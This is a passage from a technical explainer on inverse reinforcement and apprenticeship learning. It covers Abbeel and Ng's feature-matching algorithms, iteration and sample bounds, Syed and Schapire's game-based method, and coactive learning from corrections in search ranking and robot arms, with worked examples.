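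They also construct datasets on which maximum entropy methods and methods based on ranking the teachers keep a fixed error, even as the guarantee for their own method becomes arbitrarily tight. Maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever teachers do often, including their common mistakes. These constructions prove that the other methods can fail, though they don't show how often this happens with real people.

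Some ambiguity remains even with perfect bounds, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. That reward stays in the set however many teachers the learner watches, so Kim and colleagues have to add further criteria to avoid it. Finding the bounds is a harder problem, because measuring how far a teacher falls short requires some knowledge of the best policy and the true weights, which the learner is trying to discover. A robotics company may be able to estimate an operator's skill from separate tests, but not from the demonstrations alone.

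## How can a learner match the teacher without knowing the weights?

Abbeel and Ng avoided this circularity by not trying to find the teacher's weights. Their learner looks for a policy that collects the same features as the teacher on average. Such a policy is about as good as the teacher's, whatever the weights are. Because the learner only tries to do as well as the teacher, it doesn't need to know how far the teacher falls short of the best policy.

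### Similar features mean similar value

Let π be a policy whose feature expectations lie within a straight-line distance ε of the teacher's. The difference in value between the two policies is

|w∗ᵀμ(teacher) − w∗ᵀμ(π)| = |w∗ᵀ(μ(teacher) − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w∗‖ ‖μ(teacher) − μ(π)‖ ≤ ε.

The equality holds because the reward is linear. The next step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. A weighted sum of differences is at most the length of the weight vector times the length of the difference vector, and it reaches that maximum when the two vectors point in the same direction. The last step uses Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. A vector's length never exceeds the sum of its entries' absolute values, so ‖w∗‖ is at most 1.

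For example, if a policy collects 0.03 more closeness to doors than the teacher and 0.04 less deviation, the distance is 0.05. Under the car teacher's weights, scaled to (−0.75, −0.25), this policy earns 0.0125 less reward than the teacher. The loss could be larger under other weights, but it can't exceed 0.05 if they meet the assumption.

The inequality holds for all these weight vectors, so the learner doesn't have to know the right one. It also holds for a teacher who makes mistakes, because the derivation doesn't assume the teacher's policy is optimal.

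### The algorithm

The learner still has to find a policy with the right feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng do this by repeatedly guessing weights and computing the best policy for each guess:

1. Pick any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that put the teacher as far ahead as possible of every policy found so far. Let t be the teacher's lead over the closest of them.
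3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for the reward wᵀφ.
5. Calculate the feature expectations of this policy, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

This is the max-margin version. In symbols, step 2 computes

t = max over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of minⱼ wᵀ(μ(teacher) − μ(πⱼ)).

Ng and Russell's similar loop kept the problem linear by limiting each weight separately. Limiting the length of the whole weight vector makes it a quadratic program. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only the teacher's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the learner's policies.

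The projection version replaces the quadratic program with simple arithmetic. It keeps a single running point μ̄, which starts at the feature expectations of the initial policy. The weights are the difference between the teacher and this point, w = μ(teacher) − μ̄, and t is the length of that difference. After computing the best policy for these weights, the learner draws a line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations and moves μ̄ to the point on the line closest to the teacher:

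μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ(new) − μ̄), where α = (μ(new) − μ̄)ᵀ(μ(teacher) − μ̄) / ‖μ(new) − μ̄‖².

Maximum margin planning uses a feature difference to adjust its weights. In the projection method, the feature difference is itself the weight vector.

### Three paths, two iterations

The robot car can again choose between the teacher's path (0.2, 0.5), the path past the doors (0.8, 0.1) and the detour (0.1, 0.9). Each trip consists of one path, so a policy that always takes the same path has that path's features as its feature expectations. The learner starts with the path past the doors.

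| Iteration | Running point | Distance to teacher | Weights | Best path under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.10) | 0.72 | (−0.60, 0.40) | Detour |
| 2 | (0.34, 0.62) | 0.19 | (−0.14, −0.12) | Teacher's |
| End | (0.20, 0.50) | 0 | | |

The first weights reward deviation because the teacher deviated more than the learner did. That sign is wrong, and it sends the car on the detour. On the line between the learner's first path and the detour, the closest point to the teacher is (0.34, 0.62). This point is higher than the teacher on both features, so the next weights penalize both. The teacher's path is the best under those weights, so the learner takes it and matches the teacher.

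The max-margin version takes the same steps here, apart from the length of the weight vector. The two versions can differ once there are more policies, because the max-margin version can use any mixture of the policies found so far, while the projection version can only mix the running point with the newest policy.

### Why the result is a set or a mixture

No single path has the features (0.34, 0.62), but the car can match them on average by taking the detour on 65 percent of trips and the path past the doors on the other 35 percent. This is an example of a mixed policy, which picks one policy at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. Its feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of picking each one.

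With ε = 0.2, the learner would have stopped here with two policies. The stopping rule ensures that, for any allowed weights, at least one of them is within ε of the teacher, but which one depends on the weights. Under the true weights, (−0.75, −0.25), the detour loses only 0.025 compared with the teacher's path, and the path past the doors loses 0.35. If the weights were (−0.4, −0.6), the path past the doors would lose nothing and the detour would lose 0.2. The learner can't tell these cases apart, since the teacher's choice is consistent with both sets of weights.

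Abbeel and Ng suggest that either a designer can test the policies and pick an acceptable one, or the learner can use the mixture closest to the teacher. In the example, the mixture loses about 0.13 under either set of weights. It is much worse than the detour for the actual teacher, but nobody has to judge the policies. A mixture needs at most k + 1 policies, where k is the number of features, so the designer also has to examine at most k + 1.

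Some users may not want a car that picks its driving style at random each morning. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) describes how to turn a mixture of policies into a single policy with the same feature expectations. In each state, the single policy takes each action in proportion to how often the mixture takes it there, with later visits discounted. This policy still chooses at random, but at every step instead of once at the start.

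### The final weights may be far from the teacher's

The last weights in the example penalize doors 1.14 times as heavily as deviation, while the teacher's ratio is 3. These weights fit the teacher's choice, but a learner using them would pick the wrong path in the later choice between (0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.6), just as it would with (−1, −1).

A learner can match the teacher without knowing the reward weights because the algorithm picks weights that expose the largest remaining difference between the two. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) uses the term "witness" for such weights. When the match is perfect, the difference is zero and there is no witness. The paper also presents a method that moves the policy's features toward the teacher's without computing a witness.

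Apprenticeship learning therefore loses much of the transferability that Ng and Russell valued in rewards, because its guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner matched the teacher. Even in that environment, many policies can have the same feature expectations. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this point to Ziebart and colleagues, whose maximum entropy model selects one distribution over paths. The policy that Abbeel and Ng's method finds, by contrast, can depend on where the search started.

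### How many iterations?

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem applies to both versions. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm stops after at most

n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

iterations. The O hides a constant factor. The proof shows that each iteration multiplies the distance to the teacher by at most √k / √(k + (1−γ)²ε²), as long as the distance is still above ε. The initial distance is at most √k/(1−γ).

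The factor (1−γ) converts discounted totals to a per-step scale. With γ = 0.99, totals can reach 100, so ε(1−γ) = 0.1 means an error of 10. With this error and k = 64 features, the distance is guaranteed to shrink by only about 0.008 percent per iteration, and the proof gives an upper bound of about 56,000 iterations. The lemma behind the theorem states a weaker factor, with k in place of √k, which would raise the bound to 3.6 million. The theorem's proof uses √k, as does *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025), which works through the argument in more detail.

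Zahavy and colleagues improved the bound by recognizing that the projection method was a much older algorithm. Each deterministic policy's feature expectations form a point in space, and mixtures of these policies fill the shape between the points. The learner looks for the point in this shape closest to the teacher's feature expectations. It can't list the shape's corners, because there may be as many as |A|^|S|, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For a 128-by-128 grid with four actions, that is 4^16,384.

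Frank and Wolfe's method from 1956 works without such a list. To minimize a function over a shape, it finds the corner that lies furthest in the downhill direction and moves partway toward it. For the function ½‖x − μ(teacher)‖², the downhill direction at μ̄ is μ(teacher) − μ̄, which is the projection method's weight vector. The furthest corner belongs to the best policy for those weights, and the best distance to move is the α above, so the two algorithms are the same. Zahavy and colleagues note that optimization researchers nonetheless classify Frank-Wolfe as a "projection-free" method, because it never projects onto the whole shape.

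The standard analysis of Frank-Wolfe removes the logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's bound, which reduces the limit in the 64-feature example from 56,000 iterations to about 26,000.

A modified version of Frank-Wolfe can also take "away steps", which remove probability from policies that earlier iterations added and that now keep the mixture from getting closer to the teacher. With these steps, the number of iterations grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². The speed also depends on a geometric property of the shape, and the guarantee is of little practical use if the value of that property is very small. Zahavy and colleagues leave bounding it for a given task to future work. In their tests on a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator, away steps brought the learner closer to the teacher in the same number of iterations.

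### How many demonstrations?

So far, the learner has known the teacher's feature expectations exactly. In practice, it estimates them by averaging over m recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng's second theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner comes within ε of the teacher's value for every allowed weight vector if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The proof splits the allowed error ε in half. With this many trajectories, the k averages are probably all accurate enough to put the whole estimate within ε/2 of the true value. The algorithm then has to get within ε/2 of the estimate.

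For k = 64, δ = 0.05 and ε(1−γ) = 0.1, the formula gives 12,800 × ln(2,560), or about 100,000 trajectories, which is more than any human teacher would supply. Yet Abbeel and Ng report that a few trajectories were enough to approach the teacher's performance in their gridworld, which had 64 features.

The difference arises partly because the theorem allows for the worst possible features, in which all 64 averages vary widely. In the gridworld, each feature indicates whether the learner is in a particular region. The learner is always in exactly one region, so on the per-step scale the features of any trajectory add up to 1. This keeps the typical error of the whole estimate to at most 1/√m for m trajectories. About 400 trajectories bring it down to 0.05, which is the half of the allowed error that the proof assigns to sampling. The theorem also covers all allowed weights, while each run of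 the experiment had only one true reward.

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2008) derived a smaller bound on the number of trajectories needed. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, the loss can't exceed the largest gap on any single feature, so the learner only has to make that gap small, rather than the straight-line distance over all features. With exact planning, the bound for the same settings is about 14,000 trajectories. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and Syed and Schapire believe it also applies to the projection method.

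The dependence on 1/ε² is harder to avoid. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, studied learners that see the features the teacher collected but not the teacher's actions. Their hardest case has two states, and the teacher spends slightly more than half the time in the better one. Working out which state the teacher prefers is like detecting a slight bias in a coin, which takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. A learner that sees the actions of a deterministic teacher can succeed with a number of observations proportional to 1/ε.

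They also prove that no amount of demonstration data is enough if the learner doesn't know how actions change the state. It may know which state the teacher prefers, but it has to try actions to find out how to get there. Abbeel and Ng avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can already compute the best policy for any reward.

### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng divided the 128-by-128 gridworld into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, with one feature per region. Each region had a 10 percent chance of receiving a positive reward and otherwise had none. Each of the four actions had a 30 percent chance of failing and causing a random move. The teacher followed the optimal policy.

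With exact feature expectations, both versions converged at similar rates, and the projection version did slightly better. The plot covers 30 iterations, far fewer than the tens of thousands the theorem allows for.

They then varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100,000 and compared apprenticeship learning with three ways of copying the teacher. One method repeated the teacher's action in any cell where it had seen the teacher and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region. One of these always took the teacher's most common action in that region, and the other chose actions at random in the same proportions as the teacher.

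Apprenticeship learning needed far fewer trajectories than any of these methods to approach the teacher's performance. The region rules never approached it, because one rule for 256 cells is too coarse. Cell-by-cell copying fails wherever it has no example to copy. Gammelli and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of imitation, since small errors lead the learner into states that the teacher rarely or never visited. A learner with an estimated reward can plan a way back from such states. Apprenticeship learning did even better when the researchers told the learner in advance which regions had rewards, though not how large the rewards were.

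The comparison favored apprenticeship learning in two ways. The learner knew exactly how the grid worked, information the copying methods did not use. The researchers also scored the best policy in the set the algorithm returned, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward.

### Five driving styles

The driving experiment had no true reward. One author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car moved at a fixed 25 meters per second, faster than the other traffic, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. The 15 features recorded the car's lane, including off-road on either side, and the distance to the nearest car in that lane.

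The styles were "nice" (avoid collisions, then prefer lanes further to the right), "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible), "right lane nice" (leave the right lane only to avoid cars), "right lane nasty" (drive off-road on the right and return to hit cars), and "middle lane" (stay in that lane regardless of other cars). After 30 iterations, the researchers inspected the policies and chose one for each style. Each cell below gives the teacher's feature expectation, the learned policy's, and the weight that produced that policy.

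| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.00 / 0.00 / −0.077 | 0.13 / 0.09 / 0.008 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.008 | 0.60 / 0.60 / 0.032 | 0.07 / 0.08 / −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.234 | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.009 | 0.47 / 0.32 / 0.049 | 0.47 / 0.58 / 0.058 | 0.00 / 0.00 / −0.006 |
| Right lane nice | 0.00 / 0.00 / −0.106 | 0.00 / 0.00 / −0.057 | 0.00 / 0.00 / −0.039 | 0.71 / 0.74 / 0.093 | 0.29 / 0.26 / 0.008 |
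| Right lane nasty | 0.06 / 0.06 / 0.108 | 0.00 / 0.00 / −0.049 | 0.00 / 0.00 / −0.067 | 0.29 / 0.27 / 0.059 | 0.71 / 0.73 / 0.056 |
| Middle lane | 0.06 / 0.05 / 0.009 | 0.00 / 0.00 / −0.277 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.813 | 0.00 / 0.00 / −0.510 | 0.00 / 0.00 / −0.015 |

Most of the learned policies are close to the teacher. The worst match is the nasty style, where the learned policy spends 32 percent of the time in the middle lane and the teacher 47 percent. A driver who only wants to hit cars may not care about this difference, but the algorithm had no way to detect that. The guarantee also doesn't ensure a close match here, because it applies to the mixture, or to some policy in the set, and the researchers picked a single policy by eye.

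Abbeel and Ng remark that the learned weights generally make intuitive sense, even though their theory doesn't guarantee it. The collision weights have the right sign for both nice styles and both nasty ones. Other weights have no basis in the demonstration. In the middle-lane style, for example, the penalty for the right lane is almost twice the penalty for the left lane, although the teacher never used either.

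Without a true reward, the researchers couldn't calculate how much value the learned policies lost. Instead, they judged that the algorithm had "qualitatively" reproduced every style, and posted videos. This is reasonable evidence that two minutes of driving can be enough to convey a style, but weaker evidence that the learner can reproduce a style without help, because the people who chose the policies already knew which style they were looking for.

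### Doing better than the teacher

The inequality limits the difference in value in both directions, so a learner that matches a poor teacher will be about equally poor. Suppose the car's teacher has overlooked a fourth path with features (0.1, 0.4), which is better than the teacher's path on both features. The projection method finds this path in its second iteration, but to match the teacher it takes the fourth path on only 57 percent of trips and uses the detour and the path past the doors for the rest. The features of this mixture are within 0.005 of the teacher's. Taking the fourth path every time would have been worth 0.1 more than the teacher's path.

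Syed and Schapire removed the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows the sign of each weight. The designer defines every feature so that more of it is never worse, which makes all the weights nonnegative, and scales them to add up to 1. The learner then plays a game against an imaginary opponent. The learner chooses a mixed policy ψ, and the opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst relative to the teacher:

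v∗ = max over ψ of min over w of wᵀ(μ(ψ) − μ(teacher)).

The learner's guaranteed lead, v∗, is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v∗ would be the same if the opponent had to choose the weights first. The learner could then respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the teacher's. In the example, the fourth path improves both features by 0.1, so v∗ is 0.1 and the learner always takes that path.

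Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds such a policy by starting with equal weights and computing the best policy for them. It then lowers the relative weight of features on which the learner is ahead of the teacher and raises it where the learner is behind. After many rounds, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies it computed. For 64 features and the earlier settings, their theorem requires about 17,000 rounds. Doubling the number of features raises this to about 20,000, but it would double the Frank-Wolfe bound for the projection method.

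A driving simulator experiment compared the two methods, using features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One teacher drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, hitting 1.1 cars per second. The projection method matched this behavior exactly, while the game-based learner drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another teacher drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection method copied this behavior too, with 2.23 collisions per second, while the game-based learner drove at medium speed without hitting anything.

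The second result is an improvement only if the designer is right about the signs of the weights. If this teacher wanted to hit cars, the game-based learner did worse by the teacher's weights. It could not have learned Abbeel and Ng's nasty style, because the designer had ruled out a preference for collisions. Syed and Schapire advise designers who are unsure of a sign to include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature makes v∗ zero, and the learner imitates the teacher again.

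Their method can run without a teacher by looking for the policy with the best worst-case value. In the simulator, this policy also drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road, so the bad teacher's demonstration seems not to have affected the learner's behavior.

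## How does a correction change the weights?

Apprenticeship learning starts from recordings of a teacher doing the whole task. Sometimes a person can't do the task well enough to record it but can still improve on someone else's attempt. For example, a person searching the web couldn't write out the best ranking of pages for a query, but can see that the second result is more useful than the first. Coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims developed with search engines and recommender systems in mind, needs only such improvements.

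Each round has three steps:

1. In state s, the learner proposes the action a that scores highest under its current weights ŵ.
2. The teacher returns an action ā that is better, though not necessarily the best.
3. The learner adds the feature difference to its weights: ŵ ← ŵ + φ(s,ā) − φ(s,a).

Shivaswamy and Joachims call this algorithm the preference perceptron. They first published it in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011) and gave their fullest account in *Coactive Learning* (2015). The weight on a feature rises if the teacher's action has more of it than the learner's, and falls if it has less. If the teacher accepts the proposal, the difference is zero and the weights don't change.

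### Three corrections to the car

The robot car starts with the weights (−1, −2) and chooses the path past the doors, which has features (0.8, 0.1). The teacher replies with a path with features (0.2, 0.5). Adding the feature difference, (−0.6, 0.4), to the old weights gives new weights of (−1.6, −1.6). Under these weights, the teacher's path scores −1.12 and the path past the doors scores −1.44, so the car now takes the teacher's path.

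The ratio of the two weights is now 1, while the teacher's is 3, so the car still gets the later choice between (0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.6) wrong. It needs two more corrections to get it right.

| Correction | Learner's path | Teacher's reply | Feature difference | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.5) | (−0.6, 0.4) | (−1.6, −1.6) |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (−1.8, −1.2) |
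| 3 | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (−2.0, −0.8) |

The size of each step depends on how much the features differ, not on how much the teacher minds the mistake.

The first correction would also have worked if the teacher had pointed to a path that was better than the car's but not the best. Suppose a fourth path, with features (0.5, 0.3), lies halfway between the path past the doors and the path at (0.2, 0.5), and the teacher points to it. The difference is then only (−0.3, 0.2), and the weights become (−1.3, −1.8). With these weights, the path past the doors scores −1.22, the halfway path −1.19, and the path at (0.2, 0.5) −1.16. The car therefore picks the best path even though the teacher never showed it that path.

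### How good does a correction have to be?

To the teacher, the learner's path is worth −2.5, the halfway path −1.8 and the best path −1.1. The latent loss is the gap between the learner's path and the best one, which is 1.4, and the correction recovers 0.7, or half of it. Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the quality of feedback by this fraction, α. Feedback is strictly α-informative if every correction recovers at least a fraction α of the latent loss, where 0 < α ≤ 1. The halfway path meets this condition with α = 0.5, and a teacher who always returns the best action meets it with α = 1. Doubling all of the teacher's weights doesn't change α, because α is a ratio.

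People sometimes make things worse, so the general definition adds a slack term ξ for each round:

w∗ᵀ(φ(s,ā) − φ(s,a)) = α · w∗ᵀ(φ(s,a∗) − φ(s,a)) − ξ.

The left side is the improvement from the correction, and the right side is the required share of the latent loss minus the slack ξ. If the car's teacher mistakenly returns a path at (0.9, 0.1), which is worth −2.8, the improvement is −0.3. With α = 0.5, the correction should have gained 0.7, so ξ = 1.0. Lowering α to 0.1 reduces the slack to 0.44. Any feedback fits the definition if the slack is large enough, so the definition is useful only when the slack is small.

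The 2012 paper requires ξ to be zero or more, but the 2015 paper allows negative values, so an unusually good correction can make up for a bad one. For example, a teacher who returns the best path when α = 0.5 gains 1.4 instead of the required 0.7, which gives a slack of −0.7. Shivaswamy and Joachims also define a weaker condition that has to hold only on average over the teacher's possible replies.

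There is also slack when the teacher doesn't correct a suboptimal action. If the learner's action earns 0.8 less reward than the best action, the improvement without a correction is zero, so ξ = 0.8α.

### Why the average loss shrinks

The preference perceptron comes with a limit on its average regret after T rounds:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w∗‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ ξₜ,

where R is the greatest length that a list of features can have. If the feedback is strictly α-informative, the slack term disappears and the average latent loss falls toward zero, even though the learner never observes a single one of those losses.

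The proof compares two quantities, the length of the learner's weight vector and its product with the teacher's weights. Let dₜ be the feature difference in round t, and let the weights start at zero. After the update in round T, the squared length is

‖ŵ_{T+1}‖² = ‖ŵ_T‖² + 2ŵ_Tᵀd_T + ‖d_T‖².

The learner chose the action that scored highest under its current weights, so the teacher's reply can't score higher, and the middle term is zero or negative. The last term is at most 4R² because neither feature vector is longer than R. The squared length of the weight vector therefore grows by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds the vector's length is at most 2R√T.

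The product with the teacher's weights grows by w∗ᵀdₜ in each round, which is exactly the improvement from that round's correction. After T rounds, w∗ᵀŵ_{T+1} is the sum of all the improvements. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

Σ w∗ᵀdₜ ≤ ‖w∗‖ ‖ŵ_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R‖w∗‖√T.

By the definition of α-informative feedback, the improvements add up to α times the total latent loss, minus the total slack. Substituting this into the left side and dividing by αT gives the bound.

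The car's first correction shows both quantities. The squared length of its weights rose only from 5 to 5.12, while their product with the teacher's weights rose from 5 to 6.4, a gain of 1.4, the latent loss of the original path. If the car went on making mistakes of that size, the product would have to grow in proportion to T while the length grew only with √T, and eventually it would break the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. (The car didn't start from zero weights, but this adds only a term that shrinks with 1/T.)

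The learner doesn't need to know α, and the states can be different in every round. The number of features doesn't appear in the bound, although adding features can increase R or the length of w∗. The bound is loose. If both of the car's features lie between 0 and 1 and α is 0.5, it guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 only after 32,000 rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in every case, though some algorithms achieve faster rates under further assumptions.

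Suppose a teacher ignores every loss below 1.0, as Schmittle and colleagues' programmed teachers did, and corrects all others strictly α-informatively. Each ignored round has a slack of at most α × 1.0, so the slack term can be as large as 1.0 however long learning goes on. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the car will ever do better than the teacher's tolerance.

### Do people's clicks improve a ranking?

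The theorem is useful only if people's feedback is usually an improvement. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether it is with records from an earlier experiment, in which 16 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions. On average, a student entered 2.2 queries and clicked on 1.8 results per question.

No student wrote out a better ranking, so the researchers built one from the clicks. They took the results of the student's first query and moved to the top every page the student clicked while working on that question. If a search returns A, B, C, D and the student clicks B and D, the inferred ranking is B, D, A, C. Five other students judged how relevant the pages were, and the researchers used these judgments to score each ranking with a standard formula that gives more weight to the top of the list.

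The click-based ranking was better than the original on about 60 percent of queries and worse on about 10 percent. The two scored equally on the remaining 30 percent, mostly because the student had clicked only on the top result or on nothing, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The experimenters had reversed the top ten results for about a third of the students and swapped the first two for another third, and clicks gave accurate preferences in these groups as well. This accuracy matters for the theory because a learner that starts with poor weights will show people poor rankings, which make good pages harder to find but are also easier to improve.

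This is good evidence that clicks usually indicate a better ranking than the one shown, at least for students answering factual questions. It is weaker evidence about α, because the study counted improvements without comparing them with the best possible ranking. The study also used judges' assessments of relevance in place of the searcher's own weights, which nobody could observe.

### Movies and web pages with simulated users

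To measure regret, Shivaswamy and Joachims had to know each user's weights, so they simulated the users. For movie recommendation, they used the MovieLens dataset, which has a million ratings from 6,040 people. They used the ratings from half of these people to derive a list of features for each movie. For each of the other 3,020, they found the weights that best fitted that person's ratings and treated these as w∗. The learner recommended a movie, the simulated user replied with a better one, and both movies were removed from the pool. In the 2012 version, each user received 1,500 recommendations.

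The simulated users were set to return the worst movie that satisfied the chosen α. Even so, for moderate values of α, the average regret fell substantially within tens of rounds.

The web-ranking experiment used a public Yahoo! dataset in which each page has a relevance label from 0 to 4 for a given query. The features of a ranking were those of its top five pages, with less weight on lower positions. The simulated user read down the list until moving five of the pages to the top would improve the ranking by at least the amount α required. By the formula, feedback with α = 0.1 could lead to ten times as much regret as feedback with α = 1, but the measured difference was much smaller. One reason is that moving five pages often improved the ranking by more than α required.

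In a second version, the simulated user looked at the top ten pages and moved up the five with the highest relevance labels. No weighted sum of the features fits these labels perfectly, so the feedback sometimes contradicted w∗. Regret leveled off above zero, as expected from the slack term. Users who looked at 25 pages instead of ten caused slightly more regret, because with more pages to choose from, they were more likely to pick one whose label was too high for its value.

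Shivaswamy and Joachims compared the perceptron with two other learners:

- A ranking support vector machine, which fits weights to all the past feedback at once, did about as well on web pages when the feedback was noise-free. It did worse on movies, and over most of the range in both tasks when the feedback was noisy. The web experiment took about 20 hours with this method and 20 minutes with the perceptron, although the researchers retrained the machine only when the data had grown by 10 percent.
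- A dueling bandit algorithm tries a random change to its weights and asks the user which of the two versions gives better results. On web pages, the perceptron needed fewer than 100 rounds to match what this algorithm achieved in about 28,000. The bandit has to guess a direction, while a correction supplies one.

These results show that the perceptron learns much faster than its worst-case bound suggests. They aren't evidence about people, because the users followed rules that the researchers wrote, with weights taken from a linear fit.

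### Correcting a robot arm

Demonstrating a task is especially hard with a robot arm because the teacher has to specify the position of the hand and the angles of all the joints at every moment. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) let people correct one part of a planned movement instead. The researchers trained two robots, a Baxter at a grocery checkout and a PR2 doing household chores.

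People could give feedback in three ways. On a touch screen, they could go through the robot's candidate paths in order and click on the first that was better than the top one. On the Baxter, they could hold the arm, which then became effectively weightless, and move it to correct one point on the path. The PR2 didn't have this weightless mode, so its users dragged the point in a simulator. In each case the robot added the feature difference to its weights. Jain and colleagues call this algorithm the trajectory preference perceptron.

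The features are designed by hand. Seventy-five describe the movement, including the position of the elbow, how far the object tilts and how close it comes to nearby surfaces. Others describe pairs of objects by their properties, such as heavy, fragile, sharp, liquid or electronic. A robot that learns to keep a glass of water away from a laptop therefore changes a weight for liquids near electronics, and that weight also applies to a bowl of soup near a phone.

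The tests covered 35 household tasks and 16 grocery tasks. Experts rated 3,400 paths from 1 to 5, and the researchers used these ratings only to score the methods. The table shows the rating of each method's top-ranked path as a share of the best rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Grocery | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that ignores preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
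| Planner with some hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Maximum margin planning, retrained after each correction | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Trajectory preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Maximum margin planning did poorly because it treated each correction as the best possible path. When a person improves a path a little at a time, this produces a series of "best" paths that contradict one another. The perceptron assumes only that each correction is better than the path the person was correcting.

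Jain and colleagues adapt the regret proof to their robots. The proof requires the robot's path to score at least as high as the correction under the robot's own weights, ŵ. This may not hold when a person moves the arm by hand, because the robot picks the best of a limited sample of paths and the person may produce one outside that sample. If that path scores higher under ŵ, the middle term in the proof is positive and the limit on the length of the weights no longer follows. Clicking on a listed path doesn't cause this problem.

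In a user study, five students trained the Baxter and two trained the PR2 on ten tasks each, stopping when they were satisfied with the top path. They averaged about three clicks and two corrections of the arm per task, and the Baxter users took 5.5 minutes on average. After about five corrections, the robot's paths were better than those from a model that was trained on the experts' ratings and could not adapt to the new task.

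The students also rated each other's results. Two of the five Baxter users rated the paths that others had trained higher than their own. With so few people this could be chance, but it suggests that much of what the robots learned was common sense about eggs and knives, and less was personal taste.

### Learning from a push

In Jain and colleagues' work, users corrected a plan before the robot carried it out. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) wanted the robot to learn while it moved. If a robot carries a mug too high above a table, a person nearby will probably push the arm down. Standard controllers treat the push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and returns to its old path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing.

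A push lasts a moment and affects one point, whereas the features describe a whole path. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore spread the push smoothly along the planned path, keeping its start and end fixed, and take the deformed path as the one the person wanted. The robot then updates its weights,

ŵ ← ŵ + η (φ(deformed path) − φ(planned path)),

plans a new path and continues. This is the coactive update with a step size η.

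The derivation is different, however. Bajcsy and colleagues start from the maximum entropy model, in which a person is exponentially more likely to want a path with a higher score, and add a penalty for the effort of pushing. After an approximation, the most probable weights are those that maximize

Σ wᵀ(φ(deformed) − φ(planned)) − ‖w − w₁‖² / (2η),

where the sum covers all the pushes so far and w₁ is the robot's initial guess. Setting the derivative to zero gives w₁ plus η times the sum of the feature differences, which is the update above. The step size therefore expresses how little the designer trusts the initial guess. If the car had used η = 0.1, it would have needed four identical corrections to switch to the teacher's path, not one. When the weights start at zero, the step size makes no difference, because it only scales all of them.

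Ten people with technical backgrounds from the Berkeley community tested the method on a robot arm that carried a cup. They had to make the arm keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table, or avoid passing over a laptop. With learning, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing than with the standard controller, and the robot's movements were closer to the desired ones. They rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, up from 1.7 with the standard controller. They did not find the robot more predictable, and one said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

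The researchers chose the desired path and showed it to the participants so they could measure the robot's error, but this meant that no participant was teaching their own preference. Each task had only two features, the length of the path and the feature whose weight was wrong. The robot therefore had to learn only one weight and never had to work out which feature the person meant to correct.

A robot could also follow the deformed path and leave its weights unchanged. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) simulated both approaches with the laptop task in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. The robot that updated its weights avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, while the one that only deformed its path needed more corrections and more effort. A deformation changes the path near the push, but a new weight changes the whole plan, so a robot that has learned to stay low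 over one table will also stay low over the next.

### Which feature did the person mean to correct?

When there are several features, a push can easily change more of them than the person intended. Someone who pushes a cup toward the table may also tilt it, and the update above then changes the weight on tilt as well. The same four researchers addressed this problem in 2018 in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, and Losey and colleagues include that work in their longer paper.

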